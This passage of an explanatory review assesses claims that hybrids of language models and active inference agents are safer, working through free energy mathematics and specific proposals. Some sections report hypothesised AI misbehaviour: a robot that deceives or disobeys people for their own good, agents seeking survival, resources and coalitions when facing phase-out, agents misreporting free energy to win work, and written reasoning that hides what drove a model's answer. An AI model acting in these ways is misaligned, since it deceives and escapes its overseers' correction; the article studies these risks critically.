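# Safety claims for hybrids of language models and active inference agents

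## Active inference agents and the ways of adding a language model

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act, and also a design for building artificial ones. It comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others proposed that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its picture of the world when a prediction fails. The theory explains action in the same way, since an agent can also remove a mismatch by changing the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gave Filan the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea and can either give up the expectation or pick up the cup.

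Kulveit considers the theory's account of prediction fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and its account of action more disputed. The mathematics is also unsettled. Kulveit compares it to physics in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was still being developed and had no clean textbook version.

An artificial active inference agent chooses actions by probabilistic inference over a model of the world that also encodes the agent's preferences. A hybrid agent divides the work between active inference and a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Some researchers argue that a hybrid is safer than a language model acting alone, because its goals, beliefs and uncertainty are represented in separate parts that people can examine. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the work is divided.

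### The generative model

The agent never sees the state of the world directly. It receives observations and works back from them to hidden states, such as which room it is in or what a user really wants. For this it needs a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states change and produce observations. In the usual version the states, observations and actions all come from finite lists, a set-up that engineers call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model has four main parts:

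- A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another after each action.
- C, the preference distribution, encodes which observations the agent is built to seek.
- D gives the probabilities of the hidden states at the start, before any observation.

*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) groups A, B and D as beliefs and puts C with the agent's values. Most of the safety claims derive from this split between beliefs and values.

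*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) gives a small working example of the four parts, in an agent that picks prompts and web searches for a research assistant made of language models. The hidden states cover 33 prompt combinations, 11 search states and 3 levels of information (none, basic, detailed). A links them to seven kinds of observation, six of them quality scores from 0 to 10. B is initially set so that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and D spreads belief evenly, so each prompt combination begins at 1/33. C gives no information a weight of −32, basic information 8 and detailed information 64. These weights are logarithmic, so once the software turns them into probabilities, detailed information outweighs basic information by a factor of about 10²⁴. Anyone can read the three weights in the file, but few readers would guess from them how strong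 the preference is.

C also distinguishes active inference from reinforcement learning, the standard method of training an agent to collect as much reward as possible. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that active inference normally specifies an agent's target as a probability distribution over goal states or observations, without using reward. Formally, the preference is a kind of belief. The agent "expects" the outcomes it prefers and acts to bring them about. Kulveit gives the example of a brain that predicts a normal body temperature. It cannot simply update to accept a falling one, so the person puts on a sweater. Researchers call such beliefs fixed priors, a term Kulveit finds unfortunate.

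Designers of artificial agents often hold preferences constant as well. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs models in which data can change the beliefs but not the preferred outcomes. The notation for preferences varies. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a small c for preferences instead of a capital C, which it uses for prior beliefs about which path the world will take.

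### Once round the loop

An agent with such a model repeatedly observes, updates its beliefs, scores the available policies (candidate actions or sequences of actions), and acts. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) works through this cycle in a small maze, where a reward lies in the left or right arm and a cue at a third location shows which.

The agent starts in the centre. Its first observation contains no information about where the reward is, so it gives each arm a probability of 0.5. It then predicts the outcomes of every two-move policy. For a policy that begins with the cue, the model predicts that a cue pointing left would raise the probability of "reward on the left" from 0.5 to 1, so the agent could choose its second move without guessing. The agent scores each policy, converts the scores into probabilities that favour better policies,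 and samples one. It will most likely go to the cue first. It carries out only the first move of the sampled policy, then repeats the cycle with the new observation.

Implementations differ in the last step. The agent in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) samples a policy, as the maze agent does, whereas Prakki's agent always takes the most probable policy.

### Two free energies

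Two quantities drive this cycle, one for beliefs and one for plans. The agent updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, F:

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E(ln P(o | s))

Here s is a hidden state and o is the observation that has just arrived. Q(s) is the belief state, the probabilities the agent now gives to the hidden states, and P(s) is the probabilities it gave them just before the observation. P(o | s) is the probability of the observation in state s, which comes from A. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. E is an average, here weighted by Q, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term raises F when the agent's beliefs change. The second lowers F when the new beliefs favour states that make the observation likely.

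The same quantity has another form:

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

P(s | o) is the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule, and −ln P(o) measures how surprising the observation is under the model. Since the divergence cannot be negative, F is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's beliefs match P(s | o). Agents use this upper bound because computing the surprise requires summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which soon becomes unmanageable.

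Suppose the agent in the maze reaches the cue with a belief of 0.5 in each arm, and the cue points left. Moving all belief to the left arm makes the first term ln 2 and the second term zero, so F is ln 2, or about 0.69. This equals the surprise of an observation that had a probability of 0.5. If the agent instead kept half its belief on the right arm, F would be infinite, because the cue never points left when the reward is on the right.

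Planning needs another score because future observations aren't available yet. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives one from F with three changes. The agent averages over the observations its model predicts, replaces its current belief with its forecast of the hidden state, and replaces the model's probability P(o) with the preference distribution. The third change lets the agent use the score to choose actions rather than to update beliefs, because an observation that is improbable under that distribution counts as unwanted.

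The result is expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Its first form is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)) + E(H(P(o | s)))

The symbol π is a policy, Q(o | π) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows that policy, and P(o | C) is the preference distribution. The first term is the risk, which here means how far the predicted outcomes lie from the preferred ones, not danger in the everyday sense. H is entropy, a measure of spread, so the second term is high when the policy leads to states whose observations are noisy and hard to interpret. The average is over the states the agent predicts.

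The second form is negative information gain minus expected log preference:

G(π) = −E(KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))) − E(ln P(o | C))

Q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state under the policy, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after seeing observation o. The divergence between them, averaged over the observations the agent predicts, is how much it expects to learn. The second term rewards policies whose outcomes have a high probability in C.

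With exact inference, the two forms give the same number. Information gain is the total spread of the predicted observations minus the part due to noise, which is the ambiguity term. Substituting this into the second form gives the first. For example, suppose an agent has four possible observations, all equally preferred. A policy that leads to one certain, uninformative observation has a risk of ln 4, about 1.39. A policy that leads to a reliable cue with two equally likely readings has a risk of ln 2, about 0.69. Neither policy has any ambiguity. In the second form, both policies have the same preference score, but the agent chooses the cue because it provides ln 2 of information, even without an added bonus for curiosity.

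An active inference agent can choose actions that reduce its uncertainty only if it keeps a proper belief state. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a single "surprise" signal can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so it cannot work out which action would help.

Agents described as active inference agents do not always compute the whole formula, and the formula itself has several versions. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) used mainly the preference term for a pong-like game and added information gain only for a later set of tests. Luo and colleagues drop one part of the information term because, they argue, it hardly varies between actions. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives one version that measures risk over hidden states and another that measures it over observations, and Friston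 and colleagues add a term for learning about the model itself. A safety argument that relies on one term therefore applies only to agents that compute that term.

### Why the models stayed small

None of these methods is unusual, but for years researchers ran them mostly on toy problems. Kaul and colleagues note that earlier active inference agents for pong-like games used grids of 5×6 and 8×4 cells.

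Active inference agents are hard to scale, in large part because of the number of states and policies (sequences of moves) they must handle. In Prakki's agent, the table of transitions between prompts alone has 33 × 33 × 33 entries, almost 36,000. The agent has 45 possible moves at each step, so there are 2,025 possible policies of two moves and about 185 million of five. Most agents before 2021 scored every policy. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) identifies this as the reason they could not solve large problems and proposes a selective search instead. To reduce the number of states, more recent work by Zaghw and colleagues describes a hierarchy in which each level summarises the states and sequences of the level below.

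The other obstacle is that somebody has to decide what the hidden states are and write down how they behave. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) complains that this takes deep expertise. Though a proponent of active inference, Wen also concedes that in complex environments a numeric preference table is no easier to read than the weights of a neural network. So a preference can be explicit, in that it has its own place in the program, and still be opaque to the person who looks at it.

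A language model could help with both problems. It has learned a great deal about how the world works, it accepts free-form text as an observation, and it can write hypotheses or code that an engineer would otherwise have to supply.

### Three places for a language model

Designers have put the language model in three quite different places, and a safety claim can hold for one and fail for another.

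In the first arrangement, inference in text, the language model holds the beliefs and preferences as sentences and does the inference itself. Wen's architecture is the main proposal of this kind. Its transition model B, for instance, is a set of statements about what each operation does to a pattern, and the language model reasons in words about which plan has the lower expected free energy. Luo and colleagues built a related counselling agent called PUMA. It tracks whether a client is not yet considering change, considering it or preparing for it, and chooses its next conversational move using an approximation of expected free energy. Fixed modules, each a prompted language model, carry out the belief tracking and the other core steps.

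A formula in an agent's design document does not show that the running system follows it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent, not an active inference one, that keeps a probability together with a written summary of the evidence and revises both after each search. Murphy calls the revision "Bayesian-style" but says it is just one more pass through the language model, with no guarantee that it obeys the rules of probability. When Murphy had the model estimate likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule to them explicitly, the forecasts became less accurate, so inference in text may well work. A designer also cannot easily check from outside what the system computes. *Orchestrator* (2025), which monitors teams of language model agents with a free energy score, has to rely on an operational stand-in because the model's internal prior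 and exact likelihoods are inaccessible.

The second arrangement is a written model with a separate solver. The language model writes the generative model, and ordinary code updates the beliefs and picks the actions. One example is Pinductor, the system in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026). It gives a language model a task description, ten recorded runs and a list of what states, observations and actions look like. The language model writes programs for the starting states, the transitions, the observations and the reward. A particle filter then tests whether the programs can explain the recorded runs. The filter carries many guesses about the hidden state and reweights them by how well they fit each observation. The language model receives the failures and revises its code.

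On small grid worlds and puzzles, Pinductor matched a method that had access to the true hidden states during learning, and it needed up to 330 times less interaction than DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system. It performed worse without information about what things in the environment meant, which suggests that much of its performance depended on the language model's prior knowledge.

Pinductor is closely related to the hybrids but isn't strictly one of them, because its planner optimizes for reward and never computes expected free energy. It is still relevant to safety because the language model also writes the reward program. If a hybrid used the same method to fill in C, its preferences would be explicit and open to inspection, but no human would have chosen them.

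In the third arrangement, the control layer, a small active inference process sits above the language model and decides only when it should ask, look something up or act. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give the clearest version. Their agent keeps a belief about what the task really is, a measurement model of what each question or search could reveal, and a separate statement of which final outcomes matter. When the possible answers are all equally welcome, a question is worth asking if

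I(x; o | a) > λ c(a)

where x is the unknown fact about the task, I is the information that answer o to question a should bring about it, c(a) is the cost of asking, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. If no question passes, the agent gets on with the task. Dutta and colleagues do not present this as a rival to reinforcement learning, which can include information bonuses of its own. They offer it as a compact way to design the part of an agent that gathers context.

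Prakki's agent belongs here as well, although the quality scores it observes come from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its belief updates can therefore follow the rules exactly and still depend on that model's judgments. The boundaries between designs are even less clear in *Value of Information* (2026), which does not use the active inference label. It uses a formula to decide whether a question is worth asking, as a control layer would, but the language model supplies the formula's probabilities, first stating them and then restating them after an imagined answer.

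The way a language model is added affects whether people can read the agent's beliefs. In a control layer with its own numeric belief state, an overseer reads the same probability that the scoring code uses. However, these beliefs cover very little, perhaps only which of 33 prompts works best, and they leave out whatever the language model has learned. Beliefs held as text can cover almost anything, but the design doesn't force the model's next action to follow from what it wrote. A model written as code with a separate solver is a middle case, because the solver runs on the code that people can read, but that code may describe the world wrongly.

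### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models are already active inference agents, though atypical ones. A language model has a generative model of its input, and training reduces its prediction error. Its outputs count as actions because people follow its advice and publish its text. The main thing it lacks is a tight loop from action back to perception. A person who waves a hand sees it move at once, but text that a language model produces today may reach its successor's training data a year later, if at all.

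Kulveit and colleagues accepted that web search and learning within a conversation minimally close the loop. They expected developers to tighten it, for example by training new versions on conversations with users. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and develop a drive to make the world fit their predictions.

This thesis is about what language models are and proposes no design. Nobody specifies a preference distribution for such a system, and it has no separate belief state to read. If anything, the thesis suggests danger, because hybrid designers don't want a system that changes the world to fit its own predictions. Evidence that language models resemble active inference agents therefore does not support the claim that hybrids are safer.

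### The four claimed properties

Proponents claim that hybrids have explicit preferences, tracked uncertainty, bounded goals and inspectable beliefs. An agent's preferences are explicit if the outcomes it seeks are stored in a separate component, where people can read and change them. Its uncertainty is tracked if it keeps probabilities for the particular things it does not know, updates them with new observations and uses them when it acts. Its goals are bounded if it aims to match a stated distribution of outcomes and has no reason to maximize any quantity. Its beliefs are inspectable if people can see the beliefs that actually govern its choices.

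## Design arguments: why proponents expect hybrids to be safer

Most of the case for these four properties comes from the design of active inference agents, and little of it from tests. Several of the arguments are about agents with no language model. These arguments apply to a hybrid only if adding the language model preserves whatever made the original agent safe.

### Beliefs that an auditor can read

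The argument about inspectable beliefs goes back at least to *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023). People can see a neural network's inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them, and most networks give no estimate of how far to trust the result. An active inference agent has a generative model with labelled parts, so an auditor can look up what the agent believed, how strongly, and what each factor contributed to the decision. Albarracin and colleagues write that, at one level, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem".

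They also want the agent to explain itself. Their design has three levels. The lowest chooses actions, the middle treats the lowest level's beliefs as data and directs attention, and the top tracks where attention has gone. Such an agent has beliefs about its own beliefs, which it could report. They cite as a precedent a simulated agent that could report its emotional states.

The language model is used only at the end, to put the beliefs into words. Albarracin and colleagues describe it as a black box, but it makes no decisions, so it can do little damage to the rest of the design. It does weaken the explanation, because only a specialist can check the words against the underlying numbers. Even the underlying model is something only a person "fluent in the operation of such models" can understand. The paper contains no experiment, and all seven authors were affiliated with the research lab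 of VERSES, a company that develops active inference software.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the same case with more philosophy. On their account, an action is explainable if an observer can trace it to the agent's beliefs and desires. An active inference agent updates its beliefs, uses them to calculate expected free energy, and then selects a policy and acts. Because the agent always minimises expected free energy, the fault behind any strange action must lie in its beliefs, preferences or model, so an investigator knows where to look. In a hybrid whose language model does the scoring in words, the fault could also lie in the scoring, because the language model may not have minimised anything.

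### Caution from the risk term

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". One reason is that users can write the agent's goals explicitly into its model, as just described. The other is that expected free energy is supposed to make the agent averse to risk in the ordinary sense, which would matter in work such as robot-assisted surgery.

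This argument has some merit, because the risk term becomes very large when a policy is likely to produce an outcome that has almost no probability under the preference distribution, so the agent avoids such policies. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with another two-move maze with a cue. One arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there and the other costs the same. The middle, where the agent starts, pays nothing. According to the paper, an active inference agent visits the cue and then the paying arm, and ends with $1,000 for certain. An agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain leaves the middle but has no reason to prefer the cue to an arm. It ends with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, each with a probability of one third.

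The paper's definitions do not support this difference. Going to the cue and going straight to an arm each leave the agent with two equally likely states. The cue states are both neutral, and the arm states have preferences of +1,000 and −1,000, so the average is zero either way. The predictions are also equally spread out, so the risk term is the same for both options. The agent prefers the cue only if C makes the loss count for more than the gain.

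A reward function can do that too, as Da Costa and colleagues concede. If the designer scores the loss at −1,001 and the middle at −1, the reward maximiser behaves exactly as they say the active inference agent does. They object that nobody can say whether −1,001 or −1,005 is the right figure, and that in a complex environment the choice could change behaviour in unexpected ways. The objection is fair, but whoever specifies C faces the same choice.

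The paper also shows that any reinforcement learning agent that meets its assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. A reckless reinforcement learner therefore has a reckless active inference equivalent. The design can let developers write down an agent's preferences, but it can't ensure that those preferences are good.

### Robots that infer what people want

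One response is to have the agent learn its preferences from people. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that an active inference agent's model encodes its preferences. A machine that could infer a person's model would also learn what that person wants, and could act on it.

They define harm and well-being with a single quantity:

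well-being = log P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data the person has at a given moment, and P is the person's own generative model. A person does well when things go as that model predicts.

As an illustration they sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must obey them unless that would cause harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. For the ban on harm, they give the robot an expected free energy that concerns only h, the harm to a person:

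G = KL(P(h | a, d) ‖ P(h | d)) + E(−log P(o | h, d))

In this formula, a stands for the robot's actions, o for its observations and d for the data it already has. The first term compares the harm the robot predicts with a preferred distribution, in which low harm is much more probable than high harm. The second term is ambiguity, which favours actions that reveal how the person is doing, such as asking them. If there are several people, the simplest version uses the same preferred distribution for each.

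The robot is then supposed to learn obedience and self-protection. Disobedience goes against what people expect, so it counts as harm and the robot learns to obey. It also learns to protect itself, because it cannot prevent harm if it no longer exists.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would do what made people better off even if they had ordered something else, and that it might deceive them for their own good. They suggest limiting what these robots can do until the robots understand people well enough. They also warn that a good model of other people is just as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

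Defining harm as surprise is itself a problem, because someone who has come to expect pain will not find it surprising, and a robot could lower a person's surprise by hiding bad news. Da Costa and colleagues intend the person's model to describe how things should go, not how they usually go. But a robot that learns the model by watching people has to tell the two apart, and the formula provides no way to do this.

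No agent can yet do the learning this requires. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM, an active inference system that masters arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that parts of their roadmap work. But AXIOM learns about the objects in a game, and the capacity to represent other agents with different models "remains to be developed". Da Costa and colleagues say the laws are a long way from working beyond toy examples.

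### Wen's framework

Wen's framework of August 2025 is the fullest attempt to get these benefits from a hybrid. Wen wants interpretability from the start, without having to reconstruct a network's beliefs after training. The agent therefore keeps its whole generative model in English. Wen's examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another:

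- A (observations): if a pattern has diagonal symmetry, matching elements should appear across the diagonal.
- B (transitions): "rotate" turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees.
- C (preferences): keep the solution simple while satisfying all the test cases.
- D (starting beliefs): most ARC puzzles involve geometric transformations.

Wen also wants the agent to learn, but a fixed set of matrices makes this difficult, so the design includes four kinds of memory. "Genetic" memory is the language model, and replacing it creates a new generation of agents. Working memory is the current prompt and chat history. Episodic memory is a searchable store of past observations, actions and outcomes. Procedural memory consists of tools, code and prompt templates, which agents can share.

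The agent reasons in words about variational free energy to update its beliefs, and about expected free energy to choose a plan. It works through both forms of the formula until its conclusions from the two agree. Because the forms are equivalent, Wen treats a disagreement as a sign of faulty reasoning.

This could catch some mistakes, but the same language model produces both readings from the same sentences. If the agent wrongly believes that a liquid is harmless, both readings will rate a spill as harmless. The verbal readings also differ from the formulas. For example, one form of variational free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs, and Wen equates this penalty with the computing budget the agent has spent. Two readings could therefore disagree even though neither contains a mistake.

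A full system has many such agents, nested inside one another, with human values at the outermost layer. Wen describes the nesting in terms of Markov blankets, where an agent's blanket is the boundary through which all influence between it and its surroundings passes. Outer agents pass preferences inward, each with a precision that expresses how confident the outer agent is. High precision makes a preference more like an order, and low precision leaves the inner agent room to respond to new evidence. Inner agents report prediction errors outward. An agent can carry out a plan itself, hand it to an agent it has worked with before, or advertise for new recruits, and agents with a record of low free energy tend to get the work.

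### Three guarantees

Wen claims that this structure provides "compositional safety guarantees", and names three of them.

Proponents first argue that hybrids isolate errors, because an error in a lower agent cannot spread beyond its Markov blanket without approval from above. A Markov blanket does not provide this isolation. All influence has to cross the blanket, but nothing in its definition prevents harmful influence from crossing. A lower agent's report is an observation for the agent above, so a false but plausible report gets through just as a true one would. Faulty code can also spread through shared procedural memory, and an agent that acts directly on the world may do damage before any other agent detects it. Engineers could add permission checks that block an action until a supervisor approves it, but the checks would then provide the isolation, and they would work equally well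 around agents that don't use active inference.

Redundancy has better support, since the design allows several agents to check a critical decision. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misses a danger 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 8,000 cases. If the error comes from a language model that all three share, they all miss it once in 20 cases. Wen's design doesn't require the agents to use different language models.

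The guarantee of inherited values conflicts with other parts of the framework. Preferences are supposed to pass from higher-level agents to lower-level ones while staying consistent with human values at the top. But each agent has to turn a general preference into instructions for a narrower task, and Wen describes no test of whether the instructions still match the preference. Wen also allows agents to learn preferences "from the environment through evolution". When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent can create new agents with different preferences to escape the impasse. Wen proposes putting unchangeable safety constraints in the prompts, which fixes their wording, but a language model still has to interpret and obey them.

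Wen also makes the broader claims that minimising surprise makes an agent more willing to accept correction and that resource limits keep its reasoning bounded. Both claims depend on what the free energy objective rewards, so the nesting of agents cannot establish them.

### Side effects that Wen expects

Wen calls the work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical. Wen concedes that reasoning in natural language might become so complex that it cancels the safety benefits and makes debugging hard, that coordination might break down as specialist agents multiply, and that deployment might reveal dangerous ways of optimising that nobody foresaw. Wen also acknowledges that research into the inner workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes a system more transparent.

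More surprisingly, Wen expects instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Agents in the framework may form coalitions to share knowledge, build reputations and use them to bargain for resources. Wen recommends watching for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out".

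Wilson and colleagues illustrate this expectation with a small demonstration that measures empowerment, or how much an agent's choice of action can determine what it observes next. Their maze has cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, and an agent that enters either arm is stuck there. At the start the agent has three actions, but going left and going right have the same predicted outcomes, so it has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. Inside an arm, its actions don't affect what it observes, so its empowerment is 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

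The agent goes to the cue because doing so minimises expected free energy, and nobody had to make control one of its goals. Wilson and colleagues present this as a strength of the theory, and it is harmless in a maze. But an agent that gains control as a by-product of reducing uncertainty is also a small example of what worries people about instrumental convergence.

They also argue that physical and other external controls become less effective as empowerment rises, so overseers of highly empowered agents must work through the agents' preferences. They did not test any controls in the maze, so this remains a conjecture. If it is correct, getting C right matters more, because the other safeguards would weaken as the agent became more capable.

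Wen proposes two safeguards against dangerous convergence. Agents must state any instrumental goal in natural language as an extension of C, and auditors can inspect each agent's history of free energy. The first works only if agents write down the goals they actually act on. The second depends on free energy values that each agent calculates for itself. Since low values bring an agent more work and resources, agents under the evolutionary pressure Wen describes might come to report low values whether or not they were accurate.

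Wen recognises this kind of problem in a rival approach, Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on written principles. Wen warns that such a model may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that have no connection to its behaviour, and argues that active inference offers stronger guarantees because it rests on variational principles. Those principles apply to a system that computes free energy, but they apply to a language model writing about free energy only if the text reflects a real calculation, so the warning holds for Wen's agents too. Whether written beliefs govern what a language model does is an empirical question. Wen leaves the empirical work to the future, including proposed tests of correction, stable preferences and readable reasoning.

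### The lab assistant

A companion paper, *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025), gives the most detailed example of a hybrid behaving safely. An automated lab assistant is preparing an enzyme test when an indicator unexpectedly turns yellow, a sign of acid. Variational free energy jumps from 0.5 to 3.2, and the assistant's belief that the pH is below 7 reaches 0.94. It considers four plans and gives the lowest expected free energy, 0.2, to measuring the pH and then adding base carefully. Asking a human scores 0.4, adding base at once 0.6, and throwing the sample away 0.8. The assistant measures a pH of 6.2, adds 6 microlitres of sodium hydroxide and ends at 7.38, close to the target of 7.4, without a spill.

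The appendix gives the assistant's model in sentences, many with numbers, so a reader can check which results follow from it. In the model, each microlitre of base raises the pH by 0.2 and the sample needs a rise of 1.2, so the dose should be 6 microlitres. The same rate supports the assistant's caution, because the plan to add base at once involves 10 microlitres, which would have overshot and taken the pH to 8.2.

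The belief of 0.94 follows only with some help. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.85 that the pH is 7.4, and a yellow reading at that pH has a probability of about 0.01. Bayes' rule also needs the probability of yellow when the sample is acidic, which the appendix leaves out. If that is 0.95, and if the remaining 0.15 of the initial belief is all on acidic values, the result is

(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

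These assumptions are reasonable, but they do not produce the free energy of 3.2. With the same numbers, variational free energy would be about 3.9 before the assistant revised its beliefs and about 1.9 afterwards. Wen gives no calculation for either 0.5 or 3.2.

The scores for the plans don't follow from the stated method either. Wen's pseudocode defines expected free energy as minus information gain minus preference alignment, and the appendix lists both quantities for each plan:

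| Plan | Information gain | Preference alignment | Wen's score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | −1.85 |
| Ask a human | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.40 |
| Add base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
| Discard and restart | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.60 |

The order is the same, so the assistant would still measure first. But Wen also stipulates the inputs. Preference alignment is supposed to be an average log probability, which cannot be positive when the list of possible outcomes is finite, yet all four values are positive. Wen also doesn't explain how the assistant derives any of these values from its written preferences. Wen describes the paper as conceptual and leaves the details of computing expected free energy to later research. The example therefore illustrates how a hybrid ought to behave but provides no evidence that one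 would behave that way.

Wen's example is also less reassuring about human oversight than it first appears. Asking a human scores lower than measuring mainly because Wen assigns it an information gain of 0.5, against 0.9 for measuring. The assistant's five written preferences cover spills, enzyme activity, time, waste and record-keeping. None concerns human approval, so the assistant would consult a person only when that person seemed a good enough source of information.

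Wen contrasts the assistant with a reinforcement learning agent whose only goal is to complete the test efficiently. That agent might pour in concentrated base and splash it, and engineers would then have to add a penalty for spills. But the active inference assistant avoids spills because somebody wrote "No corrosive reagents should contact bench or researcher" at the top of its preferences, so in both cases a person had to think of the hazard. A sentence is easier to write and check than a penalty term, but that advantage comes from using a language model. A reinforcement learning agent with the same sentence in its instructions might share it.

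### Readable goals without active inference

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made an argument of this kind for language agents in general. A language agent is a program that keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as text and repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do next. Their main example, a simulated town whose residents remember events, reflect on them and plan their days in English, does not use free energy.

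Proponents argue that language agents reduce three familiar problems. First, designers struggle to express what they want as a reward. Researchers once trained a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, they could just ask it to stack the bricks. Second, trained agents can pick up the wrong goal. An agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when it already had plenty, whereas a language model understands that keys are only useful for opening chests. Third, an agent's goals and plans are often hard to inspect. People can read those of a language agent, so they have a better chance of detecting and stopping a dangerous plan.

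Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on the benefit. They start from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which imply a probability of about 10% that humanity permanently loses control, given the development of artificial general intelligence:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems seek power, that their power-seeking disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which lowers the overall probability to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions they get 1.9%. They chose both sets of reductions to illustrate their judgement, so the calculation shows how much the risk would fall if they were right about language agents, but is not evidence that they are.

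Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also answer the objection that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. They reply that the model doesn't know its outputs are driving an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first point is less convincing now that developers build and train language models specifically to work as agents. The second point holds only if people could recognise a hidden plan in the text. As a further safeguard, they suggest having a weaker, more trusted model check each plan for danger.

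Another objection is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers had already found this in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 when a prompt hinted at a particular answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive such prompts, and report that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. A result from one model is weak support for a claim about language models in general, and an agent that reads other people's messages and web pages will come across hints.

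Active inference could strengthen proponents' argument when ordinary code scores the policies, because the agent's stored beliefs then have to affect its choice. Wen's agents instead apply the scoring rule in words, so they are close to ordinary language agents with more elaborate instructions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that it may be safer to build no agents at all and instead develop "oracles", systems that answer questions but cannot act. But they caution that goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly as oracles improve, without the readable record that a language agent keeps. They therefore recommend that developers who are going to build agents anyway build ones that store their goals as text.

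## Mathematical analysis: what the objective does and does not guarantee

Proponents attribute several of the claimed benefits to expected free energy itself. They expect an agent that minimises it to have limited goals, avoid dangerous outcomes and accept correction. Checking much of this doesn't require building an agent, because the preferences and predictions determine which policy has the lowest expected free energy. In small cases, a pocket calculator is enough to work it out. The results hold only for agents that compute the formula.

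### Goals that an agent can fully satisfy

A reward maximiser can usually benefit from more reward, whereas an active inference agent tries to match its predicted outcomes to a preferred distribution, C. The risk term reaches its minimum of zero when the predicted outcomes have exactly the probabilities in C.

Suppose C gives failure a probability of 0.01, and the agent has a plan that it expects to fail 1% of the time. The risk is zero, so the agent would not lower it by seizing extra computers to make success more certain. In fact, a plan that fails only 0.1% of the time scores slightly worse, at 0.0067, because it fails less often than C calls for. The ambiguity term cannot fall below zero either, so expected free energy as a whole has a floor. (Some versions add a term for learning about the model, and such an agent has more to gain as long as it has something left to learn.)

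Few designers would ask for a failure rate of 1%, though. If C puts failure at one in a million, the same plan has a risk of about 0.082:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.082

Cutting the chance of failure to 0.1% lowers the risk to 0.0059, and cutting it to 0.01% lowers the risk to 0.0004. The agent again has a reason to keep securing the outcome, although the reason weakens quickly. An agent that samples its policies is almost equally likely to choose either of two policies whose scores differ by 0.005, but an agent that always takes the best policy, like Prakki's, will pursue even a tiny improvement regardless of any downside that C leaves out.

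Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out where sharper preferences lead. They turn a reward function R into a preference distribution over states:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

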